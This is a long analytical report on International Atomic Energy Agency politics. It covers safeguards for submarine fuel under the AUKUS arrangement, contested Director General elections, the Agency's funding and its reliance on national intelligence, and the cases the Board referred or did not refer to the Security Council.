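Much depends on the fuel. The American and British navies use weapons-grade uranium to power their submarines, which stay at sea for months. Outside estimates suggest that a single reactor holds several hundred kilograms, more than ten times the Agency's significant quantity. Rauf, who once headed verification policy at the Agency, calls paragraph 14 a loophole. He warns that inspectors would lose continuous knowledge of where the material is, and that other states would cite the precedent.

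For decades the question was theoretical. Canada planned a nuclear-powered fleet in 1987 but dropped the idea two years later, and Brazil has long been developing a submarine with its own technology. Then in September 2021 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines.

### The dispute over Australia

Australia plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones that carry conventional weapons. In March 2023 it asked the Agency to negotiate an arrangement under Article 14 of its safeguards agreement, which corresponds to paragraph 14 of the model. According to the IAEA (2024), the arrangement is meant to ensure that Australia does not divert the submarines' nuclear material to nuclear weapons.

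The Australian government argues that its plan carries little risk of this. Australia will receive the fuel inside complete, welded power units. The Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna told the Board in 2025 that nobody could use that fuel in a weapon without chemical processing, and that Australia has no facilities for such processing and will not seek any. An agreement that took effect in January 2025 also bars the three partners from transferring nuclear material until the arrangement with the Agency is in place. The welded units do protect against quick or secret diversion, but they also prevent inspectors from measuring the fuel directly.

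The United States and the United Kingdom defend the plan mostly on legal grounds. In September 2026 the British representative, speaking for all three partners, said that the treaty's drafters had foreseen naval propulsion and that the treaty allows transfers of uranium at any enrichment level, as long as it is not for weapons and safeguards obligations are met. The representative also accused China of using the Board's agenda to promote "a political narrative" (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026).

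China regards the plan as a breach of the treaty's purpose. Its ambassador, Li Song, called AUKUS a typical double standard, according to *Китай насърчава задълбочени дискусии между членовете на МААЕ*, a Bulgarian news article in 24 Chasa about a November meeting. By then China had put the subject on the Board's agenda 11 times. The comparison is fair, since Western governments object strongly when some states enrich uranium to high levels, yet two weapon states intend to give an ally weapons-grade uranium. But China is an interested party. It has nuclear-powered submarines whose fuel no inspector checks, and the Australian fleet would operate in waters where China's navy is active.

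Much of the argument is about who should decide. Mayhew describes how opponents of AUKUS have asked for a special committee of the Board to negotiate a model arrangement for every state without nuclear weapons. This proposal has a respectable precedent, since a committee open to all members negotiated the model safeguards agreement in 1970 and 1971. The AUKUS partners reply that each state has the right to negotiate with the Agency directly and in confidence. A committee would also give opponents a good opportunity to delay the submarines.

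The Agency's Secretariat has sided with the partners on procedure but avoided endorsing the submarines. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, negotiates the technical terms and reports to the Board. He has said that the Agency has the experience to do so, according to the *Nuclear safeguards AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors* (2024). He has also promised to send the finished text to the Board "for appropriate action".

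Nobody has settled what that phrase means. The Board might only take note of the arrangement, or it might vote on whether to approve it. In a vote, the 16 Western governments on the Board would need little outside support, and the three partners could vote on their own project. The partners would have a good chance of winning, so China's claim that they mean to bypass the Board is weak.

### Where the talks stand in 2026

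Australia and the Agency had still not concluded their arrangement in June 2026. They were discussing how to divide the planned submarine facilities into areas for nuclear accounting and how to inspect the sites, and had held further talks in Australia in March, according to the Australian mission's *Agenda item 11* (2026). Inspectors had already used the Additional Protocol to visit relevant locations and take environmental samples. As of November, no country had concluded such an arrangement, although Brazil and South Korea were also in talks, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report*.

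South Korea's plan shows how the rules may work for the next applicant. The country intends to make its own submarine fuel from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent, which is less sensitive than the fuel Australia will receive. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that China again demanded that the Board and all member states decide on the safeguards, and that the United States again replied that the Agency already had the authority to negotiate them. A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not supply nuclear material if the talks with the Agency went badly. Paragraph 14 is open to every state with a comprehensive agreement, but a country that cannot enrich uranium also needs a supplier willing to sell it uranium for a warship.

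Iran's government says it wants its enriched uranium, including the stock at 60 per cent, for nuclear-powered ships and submarines, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026). Before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, containing about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The Board would have good reasons to treat an Iranian request differently from Australia's, because Iran has a record of breaches and inspectors cannot currently account for its stock. But paragraph 14 sets no condition about a government's record, so the Agency would have to base any different treatment on another part of the safeguards agreement, or demand the same reporting terms from Iran as it had from Australia.

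## How have great powers fought over the Director General's post?

Rafael Grossi, the Director General, is negotiating the inspection terms for Australia's submarine fuel and decides how bluntly to tell the Board that Iran's enriched uranium is unaccounted for. Governments care a great deal who holds a post with these responsibilities. The first Director General was an American. In 2005 the United States tried to remove a Director General it had once supported, and in 2009 it helped elect one who won with exactly the number of votes required.

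### What the job controls

The Board works mainly from the Director General's reports, and he has a say in their timing and wording. He can also ask a state for a special inspection, as Hans Blix did with North Korea in 1993.

Rauf (2019) argues in *The IAEA* that the Director General takes direction from the Board on policy, money and management, but not on safeguards findings, where he "stands in judgement of States". The Statute does not explicitly state this exception, so his independence on findings depends largely on the Board choosing not to interfere.

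The Director General also chooses the senior staff. A new Director General can replace all six deputies and about as many other key officials, according to *IAEA*, a leaked diplomatic cable from the US Mission in Vienna. One deputy runs the department that employs the inspectors.

### Twelve votes can block a candidate

Article VII of the Statute, which governs the appointment, requires no special majority and sets no term limit. The two-thirds majority needed in a contested ballot comes from the Board's own procedure.

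Rauf describes the procedure for 2019, which followed the practice of 1997. Any member state may nominate a candidate, who need not be one of its own citizens. The Board's chair looks for consensus and can hold informal polls. If there is no consensus, the 35 members vote in secret, and the candidate with the fewest votes drops out after each round. Members vote up to three times on the last two candidates. If neither wins two-thirds, a simple majority picks a "leading candidate", and members then vote yes, no or abstain on that person alone. If the leading candidate fails, members vote on the other in the same way. If both fail, the chair calls for new nominations.

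In practice, secret ballots decide who becomes Director General. The Board must still formally appoint the winner in open session, usually by acclamation, and the General Conference must then approve the appointment, which it traditionally does by consensus.

Even a great power needs allies to elect or block a Director General. As in other Board votes that need two-thirds, 12 opponents are enough to block any candidate, and abstentions do not count. On the 2026–27 Board, the 16 Western governments could block a candidate on their own, but they would need eight more votes to elect one. Latin America and Africa together have 11 seats, one too few to block a candidate.

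### Forty years of Americans and Swedes

| Director General | Country | In office | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling Cole | United States | 1957–1961 | 1 |
| Sigvard Eklund | Sweden | 1961–1981 | 5 |
| Hans Blix | Sweden | 1981–1997 | 4 |
| Mohamed ElBaradei | Egypt | 1997–2009 | 3 |
| Yukiya Amano | Japan | 2009–2019 | 3 (died during the third) |
| Rafael Grossi | Argentina | since 2019 | now in his second |

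Many governments had expected the first Director General to come from a neutral country, but the United States wanted an American and got Cole, a Republican congressman. Rauf attributes the choice of a neutral successor, Eklund of Sweden, to the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union opposed Eklund and wanted somebody from a developing country. The Soviet bloc held only a handful of seats on the Board, so it could not block him, and he served for 20 years.

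By 1981 the strongest objections came from developing countries. The General Conference passed resolutions in 1981, 1985 and 1989 asking the Board to give particular consideration to candidates from developing areas once the current Director General's term ended. Blix, a former Swedish foreign minister, was appointed in 1981 and reappointed in 1985 and 1989. The IAEA's *Rule and Policy on the Appointment of the Director General* (1991) contains a protest by the Philippine governor, who pointed out that every Director General had come from one of two Western countries. He blamed the Board's designated seats, which he said gave their holders a prospective veto.

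The designated members could block any candidate if they acted together. In 1991, the Board adopted a timetable for nominations and consultations, but no rule about rotation between regions. In 1997, ElBaradei, an Egyptian lawyer who already worked for the Agency, became the first Director General from a developing country, with American support.

### Washington against ElBaradei

That support did not last. ElBaradei contradicted American claims about Iraq before the 2003 invasion, and Bush administration officials also thought him too soft on Iran. When he sought a third term, they argued that two terms were enough for the head of any international organisation.

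The *Washington Post* reported in December 2004, citing unnamed American officials, that the Bush administration had intercepted dozens of Mohamed ElBaradei's phone calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching the transcripts for material to use against him. The officials said the calls contained no evidence of wrongdoing. Although the sources were anonymous, their account reflected poorly on their own government, which gives it some credibility.

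The United States also looked for a rival candidate, but Alexander Downer, Australia's foreign minister, declined to stand, and ElBaradei was the only nominee. Nominations would begin again if he failed to win two-thirds of the vote (IAEA, 2005), so the United States could have blocked him by finding 11 other governments to vote no. It found almost no support. In June 2005 Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, met ElBaradei and dropped the objection, and the Board reappointed him by consensus. He and the Agency won the Nobel Peace Prize that October.

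Three years earlier, American pressure had succeeded at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose members dismissed their Director General, José Bustani, at a special session. Rauf, who was on ElBaradei's staff in 2005, cites that case as a warning to the IAEA. The United States was the most powerful member of both organisations, but it failed at the IAEA because too few governments there wanted ElBaradei to go.

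### One abstention elects Amano

ElBaradei did not seek a fourth term. In 2009 Yukiya Amano, Japan's governor on the Board, and Abdul Samad Minty, South Africa's governor, competed to succeed him. Western governments generally supported Amano, as PBS (2009) reported, and the contest divided the Board between rich and poor countries. Amano presented himself as a good manager. Minty said that the Agency's political role, which came from its reports to the Security Council, should be neither exaggerated nor ignored.

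The fullest accounts of the voting are American cables, which WikiLeaks later published. The United States voted in the ballots, so its diplomats knew the totals firsthand, but they could only guess how other countries had voted.

Amano won 20 or 21 votes in the first rounds on 26 March. Japan lobbied 20 Board members before the next day's voting, and its prime minister telephoned Brazil's president to ask, unsuccessfully, for an abstention. According to the US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/DG* (2009), sent on 27 March, Amano then fell one vote short, and Minty failed as well. The chair called for new nominations, and three candidates reached the ballot on 2 July. Amano received 20 votes, Minty 10 and Luis Echávarri of Spain five, which eliminated Echávarri. The votes that decided the outcome were these:

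| Vote in 2009 | For Amano | Against Amano or for Minty | Abstained | Amano needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March, yes or no on Amano | 22 | 12 | 1 | 23 |
| 2 July, three run-offs against Minty | 23 | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| 2 July, yes or no on Amano | 23 | 11 | 1 | 23 |

Amano gained no votes between the last run-off and the final ballot. One of Minty's supporters abstained, which reduced the number of votes that counted from 35 to 34 and the number Amano needed from 24 to 23.

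Nobody has established who abstained. The US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/DG RACE* (2009), a cable written on the day of the vote, suggests that US diplomats suspected India. According to the mission's *IAEA/DG* (2009), a cable dated 10 July, Amano told them a week later that American influence on Argentina had been crucial, and that Japan's foreign minister had already thanked the US secretary of state for it. Amano had reason to flatter his hosts, and Japan could identify only 10 of the 12 governments that had voted for Minty in the run-offs. Still, if he was right about Argentina, the United States decided the election by persuading one government to abstain.

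The American diplomats believed that Russia had first supported Echávarri and then switched to Minty to block Amano. South Africa's deputy ambassador had warned them in March that Minty's defeat would have consequences in other nuclear negotiations, including those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for nuclear exports.

Rauf thinks the separate yes-or-no vote invites this kind of deal-making. He says the process may have become vulnerable to practices such as promised jobs, vote swaps between organisations and government loans, though he does not name a case. He may have had a grievance, since Amano told the Americans in July 2009 that Rauf "was out" of his job in the Director General's office. But the July result supports his criticism of the procedure, because without the separate vote on Amano, the contest would have ended at 23 to 12, one vote short of two-thirds.

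### What the cables show about Amano

The best-known remark comes from a cable from the US Mission in Vienna, *IAEA* (2009), dated 16 October, six weeks before Amano took office. Amano had told the ambassador that he would have to make concessions to developing countries but was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and the handling of Iran. The New Statesman (2011) treated the remark as evidence that he lacked ElBaradei's independence.

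The cables also describe bargaining over jobs. Amano urged the Americans to keep the post of deputy for management, warning that they would never get it back if they gave it up. He told them Russia insisted on keeping the nuclear energy post, and said he wanted "a reliable person from a reliable country" to run safety and security. He had also asked the head of safeguards whether the Agency should change how it wrote its reports on Iran and Syria. The American diplomats saw the months before he took office as a chance "to shape Amano's thinking". Even though he did not yet hold the post, this is hard to reconcile with the United States' promise in the Statute not to influence the Director General.

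These records of Amano's relations with Washington before he took office are damaging, but they do not prove that he later distorted an inspection report. The remark about the American court is a diplomat's paraphrase, and the diplomat had an interest in reporting a success. Amano was also speaking to a government that had just helped him win. In July he had told the same mission that he would be a neutral and professional party to Iran's safeguards agreement, neither tough nor soft on the country.

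Speaking to the Americans, Israel's ambassador dismissed Amano's public statement that there was no evidence of Iran seeking a nuclear weapons capability, saying Amano needed to persuade his opponents that he was impartial. The same reasoning applies to what Amano told the Americans in private, because he had reason to please them too.

Amano and his predecessor, ElBaradei, also had a reasonable disagreement over principle. ElBaradei had sometimes acted as an intermediary between Iran and Western governments. Amano thought this was a conflict of interest, because the Agency was itself a party to the agreement it was enforcing. The United States preferred Amano's view, but he could have held it without American instructions.

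Proving that Yukiya Amano was biased would require comparing his reports with the evidence his inspectors had. His record in office contains evidence for and against bias. In 2011 he published a detailed account of suspected Iranian weapons work, which Washington welcomed, but after the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, he continued to report that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits.

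### Term limits

Governments' views on term limits have tended to depend on who was in office. In 1991, while Blix was Director General, the Philippines proposed a maximum of two terms, but France refused to support any limit. By March 2009, when ElBaradei had held the post for nearly 12 years, the European Union and the United States were asking for a limit. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, wanted to link the question to the distribution of senior posts.

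Russia opposed term limits for the Director General outright. According to the US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/MARCH BOARD* (2009), the Russian governor privately called this a political decision by Moscow, where some officials saw term limits as a criticism of past Directors General. Amano promised during his campaign not to seek a third term, but he began one in 2017 and the Board did not object.

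### Grossi wins in Vienna and struggles in New York

Amano died in July 2019. Four candidates ran to replace him, including Cornel Feruta of Romania, the acting Director General, and Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna. The IAEA announced that Grossi received 15 votes on the first ballot, Feruta 14 and Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso five. After Zerbo was eliminated, Feruta led by 17 to 16. Grossi moved ahead by 20 to 14 on the next ballot and won by 24 to 10 on 29 October (Dalton 2019, *Agency Announces Argentina's Rafael Grossi As New Director-General*). The official announcements give only vote totals, so they cannot show which governments shifted the vote to Grossi.

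In 2023 the Board backed Rafael Grossi for a second term, which runs until December 2027. He is now also a candidate for UN Secretary-General, a post that falls vacant on 1 January 2027. Any one of the Security Council's five permanent members can block a candidate for that post, whereas blocking a candidate for Director General takes about a third of the Board.

The Council does not publish its informal polls, but the results leak. Grossi came second on 30 October 2026, with nine members encouraging his candidacy and four discouraging it, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). In the tenth poll, in late November, he fell to fourth place, with seven votes for and eight against. Two permanent members supported him and three opposed him, according to Mejor Informado's *Rafael Grossi avanza en su candidatura a la ONU tras votación*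 (2026), and he cannot win unless all three drop their opposition.

Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN's top job* (2026) cites analysts who think China and Russia are unlikely to support a candidate so close to Washington. Three permanent members of the Security Council oppose Grossi, so even if China and Russia are two of them, the third must be the United States, Britain or France. The race remains open because two permanent members also oppose the leading candidate, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica.

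Grossi has stayed in his post during the campaign, which creates a conflict of interest because he reports on disputes involving the permanent members, whose approval he needs as a candidate. In November he told reporters that he was in the hands of the Council's members, according to ABC Color's *Grossi se muestra aún "optimista" de poder ser elegido secretario general* (2026). Because the five disagree about so much, he may be more tempted to avoid offending any of them than to favour one side.

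Grossi's campaign can cast doubt on his decisions, as it did that month when he proposed Alexei Ferapontov, a senior official at Russia's nuclear regulator, as deputy for nuclear energy. Ukraine had sanctioned Ferapontov over Russia's attempts to legitimise its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station. La Nación's *Polémica en plena carrera por la ONU* (2026) reports that Ukraine's foreign minister linked the proposal to Grossi's UN candidacy and demanded that he withdraw the proposal. Grossi replied that it was a staffing decision within his powers and that it was a mistake to draw geopolitical conclusions from it.

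Russia already held the nuclear energy post in 2009, when Amano told the Americans that Moscow insisted on keeping it. The choice of a Russian is therefore weak evidence that the post was traded for Moscow's vote. Ukraine's objection to this particular Russian is harder to dismiss, because the Agency has inspectors at the occupied plant.

No government appears to have proposed a successor to Grossi at the Agency. If he becomes UN Secretary-General, he will leave about 11 months before his term as Director General ends. The Board took just over three months to choose a replacement after Amano's death, so an acting Director General would probably have to run the Agency until the Board chose a successor.

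## What hold do money and intelligence give great powers over inspections?

A Director General needs governments' votes every four years, but needs their money all year and often needs their intelligence when a state is hiding something. The United States is the largest supplier of both money and intelligence, so it can influence inspections without winning a vote on the Board.

### Who pays the bill

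Members' dues fund the IAEA's regular budget. For 2026 the Director General proposed charging members about €439 million, counting one dollar as one euro, according to the agency's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). Safeguards accounted for €172 million of this, or 39 per cent.

The Agency adapts the scale that the United Nations uses for its own dues. The United States, the largest payer, is charged 22 per cent at the UN and 25 per cent at the Agency. The 21 smallest payers stay at the UN minimum, and the Agency multiplies every other country's UN share by about 0.962 so that the total comes to 100. For some of the main contributors, that gives:

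| State | Share at the UN, 2025 | Base rate at the Agency | Approximate dues for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | 25.0% | €110 million |
| China | 20.0% | 19.2% | €84 million |
| Japan | 6.9% | 6.7% | €29 million |
| Germany | 5.7% | 5.5% | €24 million |
| United Kingdom | 4.0% | 3.8% | €17 million |
| France | 3.9% | 3.7% | €16 million |
| Russia | 2.1% | 2.0% | €9 million |

Actual bills differ slightly, because some poorer members still pay a reduced rate for safeguards and 32 other states make up the difference.

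Russia has more influence than its dues suggest. It pays less than South Korea, but it has a designated seat on the Board every year and has long held a deputy's post in the Secretariat.

### Paying late

In November 2025 the Director General reported a serious shortage of cash. The EU (2025) replied that all its members had paid in full. By the following May, €124.2 million in dues was unpaid, nearly a third of the assessment for 2025, and the EU (2026) called the increase in unpaid dues unprecedented. In June the Agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August. More than half of its members had not paid, including some of the largest contributors, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

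The EU did not name the debtors, but Carlson and John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two Directors General, named the United States and China in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, published in The Korea Times. They wrote that the two countries together account for 45 per cent of the budget, roughly $250 million, and that both increasingly pay late, which they called "bullying behaviour".

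American dues tend to arrive late in the calendar year, partly because Washington has since the 1980s paid many international organisations from the budget year that begins in October. But the United States has also fallen behind on payments to other international bodies. In May 2026 the UN said the United States owed it more than $4 billion, a figure Washington disputes, according to TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had received only a fifth of its €17 million American contribution by October and planned to pause operations in December, The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* reported. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, noted that the State Department itself credits the affected verification agencies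 with advancing American security.

The Statute's penalty for non-payment is weak. A member loses its vote only when its arrears reach two years' dues, so the United States could fall about €200 million behind before that happened. The Agency's reserve is small. In May 2026 the EU (2026) was considering a proposal to raise it to one-twelfth of the regular budget, about a month's spending.

Withholding dues is still a clumsy way to influence inspections. A general shortage threatens the inspections Washington wants in Iran as well as the farming projects it may care less about, and the Secretariat decides what to postpone. The United States has occasionally tied its payments to an open political demand, as in 1982, when it suspended them after a vote against Israel. The recent delays came with no such demand. They could make officials wary of offending a large debtor, though that would be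 very hard to prove. In August 2026 Grossi, by then a candidate for UN Secretary-General, said he did not find it "illogical" that Washington was withholding money from the UN, but insisted that dues were an obligation.

### Earmarked money and free experts

Governments have more control over how their voluntary contributions are spent. Carlson and Tilemann trace the Agency's reliance on these contributions to the Geneva Group, an informal club of large, mostly Western contributors. From the 1980s the group insisted that the budgets of UN bodies should not grow faster than inflation, and later that they should not grow at all, even as inspectors' work was expanding. Governments that wanted a particular activity could then pay for it separately and attach conditions.

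The IAEA's programme and budget for 2026–27 includes activities that are "currently unfunded in the Regular Budget" and depend on voluntary contributions. In recent years these contributions have added very roughly 10 to 20 percent to regular safeguards spending, not counting much of the help governments give in kind. After the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Agency put the cost of the extra monitoring at €9.2 million a year and initially asked members to cover it voluntarily. This let the states most concerned about Iran pay for more monitoring there, while a country worried about reactors elsewhere had to find its own donors.

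Much of the in-kind help comes through national support programmes. The United States started the first in the 1970s, and more than 20 governments and the European Commission now have one. The programmes develop cameras and seals, train inspectors, analyse samples and lend "cost-free experts". These specialists work inside the Secretariat while their own governments pay them. They answer to the Director General, but their next job may depend on the government that sent them. Donors also choose which skills to offer, so the Agency can end up strongest in the methods that rich countries favour.

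The worst known abuse of seconded staff happened at the UN commission disarming Iraq, a separate body from the IAEA that relied heavily on experts lent by governments. In 1999 American newspapers revealed that US intelligence had used the commission to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The commission's successor employed its inspectors directly.

The IAEA has better protection for its laboratory work. It sends environmental samples to laboratories in several countries under code numbers that hide the state of origin, and it can send parts of the same sample to more than one laboratory. To incriminate a particular country, an American laboratory would have to guess which sample to falsify and risk being contradicted by another laboratory's results.

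### Why inspectors need other people's secrets

The Agency has no spies of its own. In June 1991 a tip from American intelligence led inspectors in Iraq to a convoy of trucks carrying undeclared equipment for enriching uranium. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors still photographed the convoy. Without the tip they might never have seen the equipment.

Under Article VIII of the Statute, each member should provide information that would be helpful "in the judgement of the member". A government can therefore share evidence about a rival, withhold evidence about an ally, and choose when to share what it has. The United States waited until April 2008, seven months after Israel bombed a building in Syria, to show the Agency its evidence that the building was a nuclear reactor.

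The Secretariat can check the intelligence it receives and decide whether to accept it. Its analysts compare a tip with the state's declarations, earlier inspection results, trade records and scientific publications. They check whether named people, workshops and dates fit together, and whether two apparently separate reports come from the same source. Since about 2000, the Agency has been able to buy commercial satellite images, which makes some of this easier. The best test is usually to visit the site and take swab samples, if the accused state allows it.

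The accused state often cannot see the original evidence. The government that supplied it may fear exposing an informant or revealing how sharp its satellite cameras are, so it may let Agency staff read a document without keeping a copy, or forbid them to pass it on. These concerns are real, but the restrictions prevent the accused state from examining the paper, signatures or electronic file for signs of forgery.

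### The pictures of Yongbyon

North Korea told the Agency in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium at its Yongbyon nuclear centre, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took swabs to check this. Separated plutonium slowly produces americium, another radioactive metal, so the proportion of americium shows roughly when the separation took place. The results pointed to several operations between 1989 and 1991, which meant North Korea might have more plutonium than it had declared.

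American satellite images showed two apparent waste stores, one of them a building whose lower floor had been buried before the inspectors arrived. Inspectors could have used the waste to work out how much fuel North Korea had processed. North Korea said the sites were military and refused access, so Blix asked for a special inspection.

On 22 February 1993 the Secretariat showed the images to the Board in a closed meeting, the first time it had shown the governors a member's satellite intelligence in this way. North Korea accused the Agency of acting on material from a hostile country. Three days later the Board, which included China, called for the inspection without a vote. When North Korea refused, the Board referred it to the Security Council that April.

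The United States influenced where inspectors wanted to go, but had much less influence over why, because inspectors had collected the swabs themselves and North Korea could not explain the results. American laboratories did some of the analysis, so the evidence was not wholly independent of Washington. But a special inspection would have tested the American claim, and North Korea prevented it.

### The "alleged studies" on Iran

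In 2005 American officials showed the Agency documents they said came from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. The documents described a small project to convert uranium, tests of high explosives and detonators, and work to fit a new payload into the nose of the Shahab-3 missile. One diagram showed a test shaft 400 metres deep with a firing point ten kilometres away. The Agency called the collection the "alleged studies".

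The IAEA asked Iran for an explanation but could not hand over much of the evidence. ElBaradei reported in May 2008 that the Agency had seen some of the documents but did not have them. It held others only in electronic form and was not allowed to give Iran copies. In a 117-page rebuttal, Iran admitted that some names and organisations were real and that it had worked on such detonators for conventional purposes, but it called the documents forgeries and noted that they lacked proper security markings.

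The American journalist Gareth Porter raised a more specific objection. He argued that the missile drawings showed a nose cone design that Iran had already replaced. This is a reasonable ground for suspicion, although engineers on a secret project might have worked from outdated drawings.

ElBaradei pressed the suppliers of the intelligence to let Iran see more of it, and resisted Western demands to publish everything the Secretariat had. By November 2011, when Amano published his account of the suspected weapons work, the Agency had more than a thousand pages of documents from the original source, further information from over ten countries, and its own evidence from interviews and purchasing records. It judged the information "overall, credible". Both the additional information and the change of Director General help explain why the Agency published.

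In 2015 the Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on nuclear weapons before the end of 2003. It found that the work had not gone beyond studies and that there were no credible signs of it after 2009. Documents that Israel took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 supported much of the Agency's account of the earlier work. The suspicions were therefore probably sound, but for years the Agency had asked Iran to answer evidence that Iran could not properly examine.

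### Iraq, 2002–03

The United States made two specific nuclear claims against Iraq before the 2003 invasion: that it had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and that it had sought uranium ore concentrate from Niger. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, after a four-year absence, under a unanimous Security Council resolution. The IAEA handled the nuclear inspections, while a separate UN commission led by Blix looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

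Iraq said the 81-millimetre-wide tubes were for artillery rockets. The CIA thought they were probably for centrifuges, but experts at the US Department of Energy thought rockets more likely. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the Security Council on 5 February 2003 that Iraq had specified the tubes too precisely for ordinary rockets.

The inspectors tested both explanations. At the factory they found thousands of rockets made from the same type of tube. They took samples, questioned engineers, and reviewed design drawings, purchase records and committee minutes. The documents showed that Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications while trying to fix a disappointing rocket, which explained the precision that had impressed Powell. Centrifuge experts also found that Iraq would have had to redesign the machines considerably to use such thick-walled tubes.

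The Agency refuted the uranium claim in less time than it had spent waiting for the evidence. It asked for the evidence in December 2002, and the United States handed over copies of letters between Iraq and Niger in early February, a week after President George W. Bush had repeated the claim about African uranium in his State of the Union address. Jacques Baute, who led the Agency's Iraq team, used ordinary internet searches to find serious errors in the letters. One letter from 2000 carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office about a decade earlier, and another cited an outdated constitution. The team also compared letterheads and signatures with genuine ones and interviewed the Iraqi diplomat whose 1999 trip to Niger had aroused suspicion. Outside experts agreed that the letters were fakes. Britain maintained that it had separate intelligence about Iraq's interest in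 uranium from Niger.

Inspectors also followed up tips about places to search. In January they found about 2,000 pages in a scientist's home, many of them on enriching uranium with lasers. ElBaradei told the Council that the papers added some detail about work and sites the Agency already knew of.

On 27 January he told the Council that the tubes appeared to be consistent with Iraq's explanation, and asked for a few more months. On 7 March, after 218 inspections at 141 sites, he said there was "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also said the Niger documents were "not authentic".

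Nine days later Dick Cheney, the US vice-president, said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The United States, Britain and Spain were seeking a second resolution to clear the way for war, but they could not find nine votes and France threatened a veto. They gave up on 17 March, claiming that earlier resolutions already authorised force, and the invasion began on 20 March. ElBaradei's report may have helped persuade undecided Council members to withhold their support, but neither he nor the Council could stop the invasion. His findings covered only nuclear weapons, and Blix had not yet resolved all the questions about chemical and biological ones. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had not restarted it.

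### Access makes the difference

The United States had more money, more satellites and more at stake in Iraq than anyone else, but it could not get the inspectors to reach the conclusion it wanted. Its intelligence helped determine what they examined. Once they could handle the aluminum tubes, interview the engineers and read the letters about uranium from Niger, they checked American claims the same way they checked Iraqi ones. The United States regained influence when governments had to decide how to respond to the findings.

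The Agency had fewer chances to check the documents in Iran's case. Inspectors could not visit every workshop the documents mentioned and did not hold all the originals, so more depended on whether they trusted the suppliers. When a state shuts inspectors out, foreign intelligence becomes more important to its case. Iran is again in that position. Carlson and Tilemann wrote that in September 2026 inspections were continuing at the Bushehr power station while inspectors waited to return to other facilities. Until they return, the Agency will have to rely on overhead imagery and other governments' reports for much of what inspectors would otherwise measure themselves.

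## Which violations reached the Security Council, and which did not?

Apart from Iran, the Board has reported five countries to the Security Council for breaching their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea (repeatedly), Libya and Syria. It also considered reports on South Korea and Egypt but did not refer either country to the Council. The South Korean decision is the hardest to defend, because scientists there had secretly enriched uranium and experimented with extracting plutonium, and the country is an American ally.

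The Agency had no cases of this kind in its first 34 years. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, found one earlier episode that came close. In 1981 the Director General told the Board that inspectors could no longer rule out diversion at one reactor in India and one in Pakistan. He said he was not alleging a breach. Both governments accepted extra safeguards under political pressure.

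The table lists the later decisions, with votes given as for, against and abstaining.

| State and date of decision | Undeclared work | How it came to light | Co-operation | Time to decision | Board | Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, July 1991 | Weapons programme; some enriched uranium and a few grams of plutonium | Inspections after the Gulf War | Obstructive | 3 months from the Council's disarmament order | 31–1–3 | Had already ordered disarmament |
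| Romania, June 1992 | 0.1 g of plutonium | New government's disclosure | Full | About 7 weeks from disclosure | No vote | Received the report for information |
| North Korea, April 1993 | Plutonium, amount unknown | Swabs and satellite images | Refused a special inspection | 10 months from first inspection | 28–2–4 | Statement, then a resolution without sanctions |
| North Korea, February 2003 | Unmonitored plutonium work; suspected enrichment | American accusation; expulsion of inspectors | None | Under 2 months from expulsion | 31–0–2 | No sanctions until the 2006 nuclear test |
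| Libya, March 2004 | Centrifuges, over 1.5 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, a weapon design | Admission after talks with the United States and Britain | Full | Under 3 months from admission | Consensus | Statement of praise |
| South Korea, November 2004 | 0.2 g of enriched uranium; about 0.7 g of plutonium | Swabs, then its own declaration | Refusals, then active help | 3 months from declaration | No vote, no finding | Not reported |
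| Egypt, March 2005 | 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride and other material; irradiation experiments | Published scientific papers | Generally good | Several months | No vote, no finding | Not reported |
| Syria, June 2011 | Unfinished reactor | Israeli bombing, American intelligence, swabs | One visit, then refusals | 3 years from the American briefing | 17–6–11 | Discussion, no action |

### Iraq and Romania

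In Iraq's case, the Security Council acted before the Board did. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Iraq then had a seat on the Board, and the United States feared that Iraq and its supporters there would interfere. The Council therefore assigned the nuclear inspections to the Director General, Hans Blix, rather than to the Agency as a whole.

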